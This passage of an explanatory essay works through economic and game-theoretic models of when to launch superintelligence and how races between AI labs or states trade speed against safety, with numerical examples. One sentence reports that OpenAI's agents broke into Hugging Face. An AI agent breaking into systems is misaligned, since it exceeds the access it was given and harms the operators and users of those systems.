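which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The extreme figure depends on defeating ageing, which is a much bigger achievement than curing the main diseases.

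Launching now and never launching are not the only choices. While safety researchers work, the risk falls, but 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. These are some of the delays that maximise expected years of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
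| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The left-hand column shows how much the risk falls each year, as a percentage of the remaining risk. If it falls by 10% a year, waiting makes sense until the risk reaches about 19%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, and the deaths during that year would cancel the gain. Delays are short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon falls far enough, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

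Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to 6.7 years. If each additional year of life is also worth less than the one before, it rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%. Under most of his assumptions, people alive today do better by accepting a substantial risk than by waiting until the risk is small.

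A planner who gives priority to old, sick and poor people would launch AI sooner, because these people have less to lose and less time to wait. A planner who thought that life beyond about 70 added little would wait considerably longer. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loss.

He argues for a late pause because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system takes five years to build, and the risk falls by 10% a year during that time. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 10% for five years. A risk that starts at 50% has fallen to about 30% by the time the system is ready, and the best pause, 1.3 years, lowers it to about 15%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause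 lasts less than four months.

If developers could have the system immediately, building it at once and then pausing for about four years would be better in the 50% case. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. If researchers learn little from the finished system, or can't contain it while they study it, there is much less reason to hurry.

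### Future generations and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in *Full speed ahead!*, partly because it leaves out everyone not yet born. In the discussion under the paper, one critic pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he does not endorse as the whole truth, and that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than about all possible future people. The critic replied, surely rightly, that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

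Counting future people in Bostrom's model lengthens the best delay and lowers the risk at launch. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay without counting them is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If all later generations together matter as much as the long lives that people alive today could gain, the best delay is about 17 years and the risk at launch is about 8%. If later generations matter ten times as much, the best delay is about 39 years and the risk is below 1%. This extension assumes that nothing else wipes out humanity during the wait, so other extinction risks would shorten the 17- and 39-year delays.

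Philosophers disagree about whether unborn people should count. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that, other things being equal, people are morally required to create others who would enjoy good lives. If so, the happy lives that extinction would prevent are probably another reason to avoid it. People who reject the argument may still care about their grandchildren's children or want humanity to continue. Those are preferences of existing people, but Bostrom's measure, years of life, doesn't capture them.

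Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. The two are the same for one person worried only about their own survival, but not for humanity, because in the second case the other 90% can rebuild and have children. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference and that it could justify lower cutoffs.

Häggström's other main objection concerns consent. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. The researcher Jan Kulveit made a related point about the surgery comparison, in which a planner rather than the patient decides whether to operate. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the options can inform a choice without settling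 who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a lab permission to launch superintelligence.

### One planner and several labs

Every result so far assumes that a single planner decides. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if", and Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls the timing. A race changes the risk and removes the planner's ability to stop AI development.

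In Jones's example with logarithmic utility, using the AI for 40 years at a hazard rate of 1% raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7. If competition doubles the hazard rate to 2% and adds nothing to growth, survivors are still 55 times richer, but expected utility falls to e^(−0.8) × 10, or about 4.5. Society would then have been better off never using the AI. Even at 1%, somebody has to switch the AI off after 40 years. Each lab would lose business by stopping before its rivals, so it has a reason to continue after the benefit to society has peaked. A lab therefore can't justify its own risk by citing the one-third risk of catastrophe that the planner would accept.

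A launch whose risk is below the 97% cutoff can still be worse than waiting. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, launching now at a 50% risk gives the average person an expected 700 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Waiting 9.4 years while the risk falls by 10% a year gives about 910, or about 210 more than launching now. A race can still lead to an immediate launch if each lab expects a rival to go first.

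A race may bring the finished system sooner, as Bostrom recommends, but it makes the pause that should follow harder. A leading lab can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates that any current lead is only months long. The best pause in his 50% scenario lasts 1.3 years, so the leader's rivals would probably have to pause too.

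## How the number of labs and their resources change the outcome

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model how the number of firms and their resources affect a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

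When more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. In the same analysis, each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, each expects to lose but still races.

### One pool divided among more labs

The following example uses a different model from the paper's, with round, invented numbers, but produces the same pattern. Equally strong labs share a fixed pool of resources. The first lab finishes after four years on average if they put the whole pool into speed, and after eight if they put in half. The risk that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is half the share of its resources that the winner put into speed, so a winner that put nothing into safety creates a 50% risk. As in the two-lab example, the winner gets 100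 and each lab loses 100 in a catastrophe. Labs and society both discount the future at 5% a year.

In equilibrium, with N labs, the catastrophe risk p is the positive solution of

(3N − 1)p² − (0.6N − 1)p − 0.1N = 0

The last two columns of the table show social welfare when society loses 900 from a catastrophe and gains either 1,000 or 4,500 from a success. These gains correspond to the earlier cases in which the winner captures 10% or about 2.2% of its technology's value, respectively.

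| Labs | Share spent on speed | Average wait | Catastrophe risk | Value of arrival to each lab | Welfare if B = 1,000 | Welfare if B = 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 13.8 years | 14.5% | 71 | 429 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 44% | 9.0 years | 22.1% | 17 | 399 | 2,277 |
| 3 | 50% | 8.0 years | 25.0% | 0 | 375 | 2,250 |
| 4 | 53% | 7.6 years | 26.5% | −8 | 361 | 2,229 |
| 10 | 58% | 6.9 years | 29.1% | −22 | 333 | 2,180 |

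The critical market size here is three labs. With four, each lab has an 18.4% chance of winning safely and faces a 26.5% risk of catastrophe, so each would prefer that nobody finished. The risk rises quickly when a second lab joins, because the first can no longer take its time. It rises slowly after that, because further rivals only add to the existing pressure.

The critical market size is a poor guide to whether a race is acceptable to society. With ten labs, every lab would regret the arrival of AGI, but society would still gain if success were worth 1,000. If success were worth only 100, even a single lab would take too much risk.

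Two labs can also be better than one, because society waits almost five years longer with a single lab. Once the benefit passes about 2,000, or a little over twice the loss, the earlier arrival with two labs is worth more than the extra risk, though adding a third lab still makes society worse off.

This result assumes that the labs divide a fixed pool of resources, but a new lab may bring its own money and computers. If a third lab is as well funded as each of the first two, the risk still rises from 22.1% to 25%, but the average wait is 5.3 years instead of 8. Whether a real new lab would divide the pool or enlarge it depends on which resources are scarce. Researchers with the right experience are hard to train quickly, whereas new investors can pay for more data centres.

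### Why richer labs can be safer or more dangerous

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings arrival forward, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. The example shows one way this can happen. Each lab begins with so few resources that it would take 40 years on average if it worked alone and spent everything on speed. Every lab then gets ten times as much.

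| Labs | Risk with few resources | Risk with ten times as much | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | falls from 42 years to 4.7 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | falls from 27 years to 2.7 |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | falls from 12 years to 1.1 |

In a race between two labs, each expects to benefit from AGI and wants it soon, partly because people prefer a reward now to one in 30 years. Spending on safety delays the reward. When resources are plentiful, the reward is already close, so the labs lose less by delaying it and can put a larger share of their resources into safety.

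With six labs, each expects to be worse off once any lab finishes, so each gains a little from delay. If resources are scarce, one lab can delay the finish for a long time by working more slowly. If its five rivals have ample resources, they will finish soon whatever it does, so it has less reason to hold back and puts more into speed to improve its chance of winning. With exactly three labs, each expects neither to gain nor to lose when one finishes, so they don't care when that happens and their resources don't affect the risk.

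In this example, risk depends on the share of resources that goes into safety. If some safety problems need a fixed amount of work, labs with more resources would have a further advantage, because they could do that work with a smaller share of them.

Dziuda's policy lesson in Harris School of Public Policy (2026), her university's account of the paper, is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the example, going from six poor labs to two rich ones lowers the risk from 27.4% to 21.4%. If only a few labs were racing, a limit on computing power would do less good than many of its supporters expect. It would delay AGI, which may be valuable for other reasons, but it would worsen the labs' balance between speed and safety. In a crowded race, the same limit would delay AGI and improve that balance.

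### When the least restrained lab sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year before Polborn's AGI paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about adding labs. In its model, each lab decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the lab with the loosest restraints.

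If no catastrophe happens, the labs compete for a prize. A lab whose restraints have looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of every lab's x^α. A high α means that a small technical lead usually decides the contest. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1, so π is the size of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe.

A lab that is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the loosest lab determines the risk. It will therefore loosen its restraints until they match that rival's. In equilibrium, all N labs choose the same level of restraint, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do.

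Suppose one of the labs considers loosening by another 1%. This would raise its chance of winning, currently 1/N, by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. With two labs and an α of 10, the chance would rise from 50% to 52.5%. Each percentage point is worth π/100 to the lab.

The cost depends on the survival elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when restraints become 1% looser. In a catastrophe the lab loses 1, and it also loses the π/N that it could otherwise expect from the contest. Both the gain and the cost are in proportion to the current chance of survival, which cancels out. Loosening doesn't pay if

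α × π × (N − 1)/N² ≤ ε × (1 + π/N)

Dividing by the last bracket gives Polborn's condition:

[(N − 1)/N²] · [π/(1 + π/N)] · α ≤ ε

The larger the left side of the condition, the higher the risk must be before no lab wants to loosen its restraints further. In Polborn's example, the critical level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range the labs can choose. The survival elasticity is then the risk divided by one minus the risk, so the lowest risk that satisfies the condition is the left side divided by one plus the left side.

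| Labs | Left side, small prize (π = 0.1, α = 10) | Lowest risk | Left side, large prize (π = 10, α = 1) | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.238 | 19.2% | 0.417 | 29.4% |
| 5 | 0.157 | 13.6% | 0.533 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 8.2% | 0.450 | 31.0% |

When the prize is small relative to the loss, two labs are the worst case. With ten labs, loosening safety by 1% adds only 0.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning, compared with 2.5 points when there are two. The lab's own loss in a catastrophe hardly depends on how many others die ("dead is dead", as Polborn puts it), and is 1.01 with ten labs and 1.05 with two.

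When the prize is large, adding labs leaves each with much less to lose. With two labs, each loses 6 in a catastrophe, most of it the missed chance of the prize. With ten labs, each loses only 2. Adding labs also reduces the advantage of loosening safety, but at first the smaller loss has the greater effect, so the danger rises until it peaks at four labs in this example. Three labs are more dangerous than two when π is above 1, meaning that the prize is worth more than the loss from the catastrophe itself.

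Polborn considers a π below 1 a mild assumption, since almost everyone would refuse a coin toss between the prize and extinction. That seems right, particularly because π measures only what a lab gains by winning rather than having a rival win safely, and so excludes cures that would reach everyone whoever wins.

His condition, however, ensures only that no lab gains from a small change in its restraints. With ten labs, the small prize and a risk of 8.2%, a lab that loosens its restraints by 30% raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 60%, while the risk of catastrophe rises only to 10.6%. The lab gains from this change, so 8.2% isn't an equilibrium. When large changes must also bring no gain, the lowest equilibrium risk is about 16% with five labs and 14% with ten, provided the labs can choose restraints loose enough to make such jumps possible. The risk is still highest with two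 labs, at 19.2%, but adding labs reduces it much less than the table suggests.

These are also the safest equilibria. Polborn shows that minimal restraint by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because no lab can reduce the danger alone. Like earlier work, he treats the best equilibrium as the one labs would naturally settle on, which may be optimistic for companies that distrust one another. If α is high enough, minimal restraint is the only equilibrium, even when every lab thinks the prize is trivial compared with the loss.

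The outcome depends on which labs are racing as well as how many, because only the lab with the highest π determines how much restraint the whole group can sustain. With three labs, an α of 10 and a π of 0.1 for each, the lowest equilibrium risk is about 18%. If one of the three has a π of 1, it rises to about 62%, and the two careful labs take as much risk as the reckless one. Adding a lab can make the race safer if the newcomer is like the others, but much more dangerous if it cares more about winning. More entrants also make it more likely that one is unusually reckless, so the argument for many labs is weaker in practice than when all labs are alike.

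### Why the models disagree about adding labs

In both models, two labs are more dangerous than one. The models differ on the effect of adding more labs, most likely because they have different rules for how a lab's carelessness turns into danger.

In the pooled-resources example above, haste becomes more attractive as labs are added. Speeding up improves a lab's chance of winning by less in a larger field, but the lab is also less likely to cause a catastrophe, because its carelessness does harm only if it finishes first. With N labs, the gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N² and the danger from the lab's own haste is proportional to 1/N. The gain relative to the danger is therefore proportional to (N − 1)/N, which is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 with two, five and ten labs.

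In Polborn's model, careless restraints endanger everyone, whichever lab wins. The gain from haste still shrinks with (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of labs. It falls from 0.25 with two labs to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, while the danger stays the same, so haste becomes less attractive as the number of labs grows. Development costs probably matter less to the disagreement, because Polborn expects his main results to hold if labs also have to pay for a stronger technology.

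A third possibility is that each lab adds its own independent chance of disaster. If that chance is 5%, the total risk is 9.8% with two labs, 23% with five and 40% with ten, even if no lab changes its behaviour. In Polborn's model, by contrast, all the labs face the same unknown critical level, so adding labs with equally loose restraints leaves the risk unchanged until the labs change those restraints.

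No single model of the race fits AI at every stage. If the first lab to reach AGI would immediately end the competition, its safety work is what matters. Until then, several labs run powerful systems, and any of them can cause harm. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not won the race. Labs that train similar models in similar ways probably share many unknown dangers, as in Polborn's model, but each also makes its own mistakes, so it would be rash to encourage new labs based on his result.

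All these models also assume that speed and safety compete. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* supports this with reports that major labs had shut down safety teams, and describes safety work as a burden on development, which developers often call the "alignment tax". The reports show that some labs were willing to cut safety work, but not how large the burden is. It may be small for work that also makes a product more useful.

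### Compute prices and subsidies

Governments can't easily set the number of labs, but they can affect the price of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which the size of the alignment tax can vary. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Any lab may cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and harms every lab.

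Let a be the percentage by which safety rises when a lab uses 1% more compute for it, and b the percentage by which performance rises when it uses 1% more compute for that. Let θ be the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. If a lab increases both kinds of compute by 1%, safety changes by a − θb per cent. For identical labs, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

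θ > a/b

Suppose a and b are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, doubling all the compute improves a lab's odds of avoiding disaster by 19%, so cheap compute is good for safety. A lab that begins with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would then have a 91.5% chance. If θ is 1.5, doubling the compute worsens the odds by 16%, which lowers the same lab's chance from 90% to 88.3%, and a tax on compute would help.

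The price rule depends on the technology, while the rule from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues depends on the number of firms, so a government that wants to restrict compute should consider both. It would need to know whether the difficulty of making AI safe grows faster with scale than safety research improves. There isn't much evidence on this. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments on how performance grows with compute but far fewer on safety.

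A small subsidy to a single lab can increase the risk of disaster, because the lab uses part of the cheap compute to compete harder. A very large subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. It creates a near-monopoly in which the other labs are practically unable to compete, so the subsidized lab can spend its compute on safety.

Which lab should receive it also depends on θ. When performance makes safety much harder, the better choice in the model is the more productive lab, because helping a weaker lab catch up leads both to cut corners on safety. When performance and safety conflict little, helping the weaker lab does less harm and can be the better choice.

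Supporting the most careful lab is not always safe either. Jensen and colleagues define careful labs as those that believe safety is hard to achieve. They find that a subsidy usually helps if the recipient is much more careful than its rivals, but often makes the outcome more dangerous if the recipient is only somewhat more careful. A government choosing among labs that all advertise their caution would struggle to tell which case applied. These patterns come from equilibria computed for particular parameter values, in a model where labs can't enter or leave the race, so they are more useful as a warning about subsidies than as a guide to setting them.

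A lab can use subsidised compute for anything. A government could instead require labs to use some of their compute for safety, but it would matter which other uses they gave up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers one lab and a regulator that limits both how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities may arrive. Taking compute from customers does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models.

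If finishing capability research would greatly improve customers' services, taking compute for safety research from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. If the improvement would be smaller, some should come from capability research too. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers and using it early cuts a 75% catastrophe risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%, without slowing capability research. These reductions depend on an assumed return to safety research, though, and the model doesn't include a rival that could serve the customers the lab turns away.

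### Mergers, commitments and public projects

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitments and a cautious public project can each improve welfare "in some environments". The pooled-resources example helps show what those environments might look like.

If two labs each put 44% of their resources into speed and one binds itself to 38%, the other responds by cutting its own share to 43%. The risk falls from 22.1% to 20.3%, and both labs are better off. The lab that made the commitment gains only 0.3, while its rival gains 2.7, so each lab would much rather have the other commit first. The commitment also has to be convincing, because once the rival has slowed down, the first lab would benefit from speeding up again.

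According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a public project could help by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private labs to be more careful. In the example, the effect on private labs depends on where the project comes from. If the government takes over one of the two labs and puts only 20% of its resources into speed, the remaining private lab reduces its own share from 44% to 39%, and the risk falls to 16.3%. The average wait rises from 9 years to almost 14.

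If the government instead adds a third lab of the same size, the private labs respond to the extra competition by raising their share to 46%. The risk still falls, to 20.7%, because the cautious public lab sometimes wins, and AGI arrives about two years sooner than it would without the third lab. But a public lab stays cautious only if politicians let it, and one they founded to beat another country would race like the private labs.

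Merging the two private labs lowers the risk to 14.5% and, if success is worth 1,000, raises welfare from 399 to 429. These figures leave out monopoly pricing, which raises prices so that some people stop buying and lose the benefit they would have had. If that destroys more than 5.8% of the total benefit, the merger leaves society worse off. In the standard textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve and no production costs, a monopolist destroys 25%.

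With a 25% loss of benefit, the merger would still improve welfare if society's loss from a catastrophe exceeded about 2,400, instead of 900. A government could also reduce the merger's harm by regulating the monopolist's prices. It can correct a bad price later but not a catastrophe, which is one reason to take the danger more seriously than the prices.

A merged firm would also remove both of the distortions that Choi and colleagues find between competitors, because it would have no competitor to beat or wait for, but it would still choose what was best for its own profits. The firm's political power would be another drawback. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that concentration across the AI industry affects how well the American government can guide development. A government that depends on one lab for its most important technology may find it hard to refuse that lab's demands.

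Another problem with national mergers is that they leave foreign labs in the race. The essay *Should there be just one western AGI project* concludes that centralising Western development might increase or decrease racing with China. A single project could protect its models better against theft, but China might try harder to steal them. The project might have a longer lead, but pausing might still be politically harder, particularly if the project was created to beat China. Merging each country's labs into one also leaves two competitors, which in Polborn's model is the most dangerous number when the prize is small relative to the loss.

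Labs could also stay separate and agree only on speed. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver that would let labs in democratic countries agree on limits to their progress. The article also gives an old objection to such plans, the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. In UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita offers a less cynical explanation, that firms may want common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can have both motives, so a regulator would have to judge the proposed limit by its effects.

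In the example, two labs that agreed to put only 29% into speed would lower the risk to a single lab's 14.5% while still competing on price. With a benefit of 1,000, society would get the full 429. With a benefit of 4,500, the same agreement would lower welfare from 2,277 to 2,200, because the labs would make everyone else wait too long. In both cases, each lab would want to cheat by raising its own share to about 41%, so the agreement would need enforcement as well as permission.

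## When fear of disaster makes labs slow down on their own

An agreement to slow down doesn't always need enforcement. A lab that breaks the agreement raises its own risk of catastrophe, and if it fears catastrophe enough, it will slow down as long as its rivals do. How much fear this takes depends on what the lab gains by winning, what it loses if a rival wins, and whether its slowing down makes anyone safer when its rivals don't.

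### Deciding once

Suppose two equally strong labs each decide once whether to build advanced AI. If neither builds, each gets zero. If one or both build, the first to finish causes a catastrophe with probability p, in which case each lab loses K. If there is no catastrophe, the first to finish gains V and its rival loses L, for example because the rival's products become worthless. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

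A lab whose rival holds off expects (1 − p)V − pK from building. It does better to hold off too if

p > V / (V + K)

This is the acceptance cutoff calculated with the lab's own stakes instead of society's. If winning is worth 100 to the lab and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 900, the cutoff is 10%.

If the rival builds, the lab faces the same risk p whether or not it also builds, so the risk gives it no reason to hold off. Building raises its expected payoff by (1 − p)(V + L)/2, which is positive whenever p is below 100%.

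When the risk is below the cutoff, each lab does best by racing, whatever its rival does. Above the cutoff there are two equilibria, one in which both labs race and a better one in which both hold off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other not to run off after a hare. People who object to calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually have this structure in mind. They are right that a large enough danger changes the game, but only if the labs believe the risk is above their cutoff.

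The loser's payoff doesn't affect the cutoff, but it matters in two other ways. Below the cutoff, it decides whether the labs regret their race. Both prefer a race to no AI at all if

(1 − p)(V − L)/2 > pK

If winning is worth 100 (V), losing costs 20 (L) and a disaster costs 900 (K), two labs both expect to gain from racing at any disaster risk below 4.3%, so they face no dilemma. If losing costs as much as winning gains, both would always be better off without the race.

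A game in which both players prefer the race is usually called a *deadlock*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from one. Over a whole race, two players who always develop safely have an expected payoff of 59 each, while two who always develop unsafely expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Unsafe development is therefore better for both until the risk of disaster reaches about 13%. Each player in the experiment bears only the risk from its own choices, so the figure would be different for a shared catastrophe.

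Above the cutoff, the loser's payoff determines how much the labs must trust each other. With a risk of 15%, V at 100 and K at 900, a lab whose payoff from losing is −100 should hold off only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. If that payoff is −900, because the lab regards a rival's victory as no better than a catastrophe, it needs to be 89% sure. Talking about how bad losing would be therefore makes restraint harder, even when everyone agrees about the risk of catastrophe.

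All this assumes that only the first lab to finish can cause a catastrophe. If every system that a lab builds carries its own independent risk p, a second builder adds p(1 − p) to the total. Holding off is then better even against a rival that builds, provided that

pK > L + (1 − p)(V − L)/2

With V and L both at 100 and K at 900, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is below 10%. Between 10% and 11.1%, racing and holding off are both stable. Above 11.1%, both labs hold off even without trusting each other.

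### Leaders and laggards

Competing labs, like competing countries, are rarely equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. After a pause, one of the states still reaches superintelligence, but safely. A state gains 1 from winning safely and 1 − w from a rival's safe win, and it loses C in a catastrophe. The winner's advantage, w, ranges from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. If a state wins by racing, it causes a catastrophe 15% of the time.

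Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s the safety of racing, here 0.85. Let σ measure technological uncertainty, which blurs the effect of speed on who wins, and let b = (1 − s)/σ. A state pauses against a rival that pauses if

(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ w(1 − P)(1 − e^(−b))

and it pauses against a rival that races if

(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ s × w(1 − P)(e^b − 1)

The left side is what a state that wins by racing loses from the extra danger, since a catastrophe both deprives it of the prize and inflicts C. The right side reflects how much pausing lowers the state's chance of winning. Between equal states with a σ of 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the winner takes everything, racing is worthwhile until C reaches about 1.6.

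The next table applies the two conditions to states with different chances of winning, with w fixed at 1 and σ at 0.1. The figures are values of C, so a C of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
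| **73%** | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| **88%** | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A leader has less to gain from racing than a laggard because it will probably win anyway, so whether both can pause depends on the laggard's fear of disaster. With a large lead, there is a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". They describe racing as most persistent when the two states are nearly level. This is true of the highest C at which a race can persist, which is 8.9 for equal states. But a modest lead raises the lowest C at which both can pause, from 1.6 to 2.8.

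Restraint is easier when the loser keeps part of the prize. If w falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can both pause once C is above 0.8 and will certainly do so above 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a similar effect, with thresholds of 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then has less effect on who wins.

The model favors pausing by assuming that a joint pause removes all the danger without reducing the technology's value, so people lose nothing by waiting. If waiting did cause losses, states would need a higher C before they paused. The paper also argues that governments increasingly perceive a high C, and cites polls, open letters and summits, including a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. This evidence shows that people are worried, but it doesn't show how a government weighs a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of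 Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

### When somebody will build it anyway

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, defend the view that rivals are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. Each can follow a baseline plan or speed up by neglecting safety. If either speeds up, both lose c when AGI arrives. A country on the baseline plan has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that speeds up.

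Speeding up against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is above a certain threshold, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to follow the baseline plan. Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country on the baseline plan has a 20% chance of beating a faster rival. The threshold is then 0.3 × 80 = 24.

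Despite its title, this model has the same structure as the others, in which low costs produce a prisoner's dilemma and high costs produce a coordination problem. The disagreement is over which problem countries face now. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the global risks and have some way to coordinate.

In their model, a country always wants to speed up if it expects its rival to, because one country's haste is enough to impose all of c and the other's care would not reduce it. They acknowledge that the result could change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one, as in the earlier example with independent risks.

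Repeating the choice makes cooperation easier. In another version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn some interim return until it does. Both start on the baseline plan, and if either speeds up, both speed up for ever after. If interim returns are the same whatever they do, this threat works when

c > chance of AGI per round × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, the loss from a race, c, needed to keep both countries from speeding up drops from 24 to 2.4. A country that speeds up first benefits only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. Otherwise, it has started a race in which both will lose c. But c has to exceed about 20 again if two countries that speed up each earn 2 more per round in the interim than two that don't. That is probably the more realistic case for companies that sell each new model as they go.

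David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter a race already under way. Two players are each ready to deploy AGI, which is worth V to the one that deploys first. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are:

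deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large D is. But deploying is worth more than zero only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100, players deploy once V passes 12.5, even though they expect to lose by deploying until V reaches 37.5. Raising D to 900 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 but moves the second to 237.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which each side survives if neither strikes first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

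Fear of disaster gives a lab that thinks it is safer than its rival a further reason to hurry. If its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and the rival's has an 80% chance, going first reduces the expected loss by 5% of D. When D is 900, that reduction is worth 45, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the lab would deploy even if the technology had no commercial value.

Tan's algebra is correct, but he assumes that the rival deploys now. A player that could persuade its rival to wait would compare deployment with safety research that raises π for both, and D would not cancel out. His result therefore describes what happens after trust between the labs has failed. One-shot games can't settle whether a lab can find out its rival's intentions before then.

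### Choosing a speed every day

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two labs that can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. There is danger only above a safety threshold, which rises at speed g. A lab's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more when they advance together.

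Suppose both labs start exactly at the threshold, each earning 1 a year, and discount the future at rate r. If they pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and there is no danger. Each lab's future profits are then worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the full α − β a year, but a catastrophe may end them at hazard rate λ. The hazard reduces the value of future profits exactly as extra discounting would, so each lab's profits are worth

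1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

The labs jointly prefer racing if the second value is larger. Comparing the denominators, the r cancels and leaves

λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth that labs give up by pacing. If α is 0.20, β is 0.10, g is 0.5 and r is 0.15, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10, and the labs prefer to race if the hazard is below 5% a year.

Both labs may keep racing even when both would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can be an equilibrium once the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), the level at which the labs begin to prefer it. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − g)α, which is 10% in this example.

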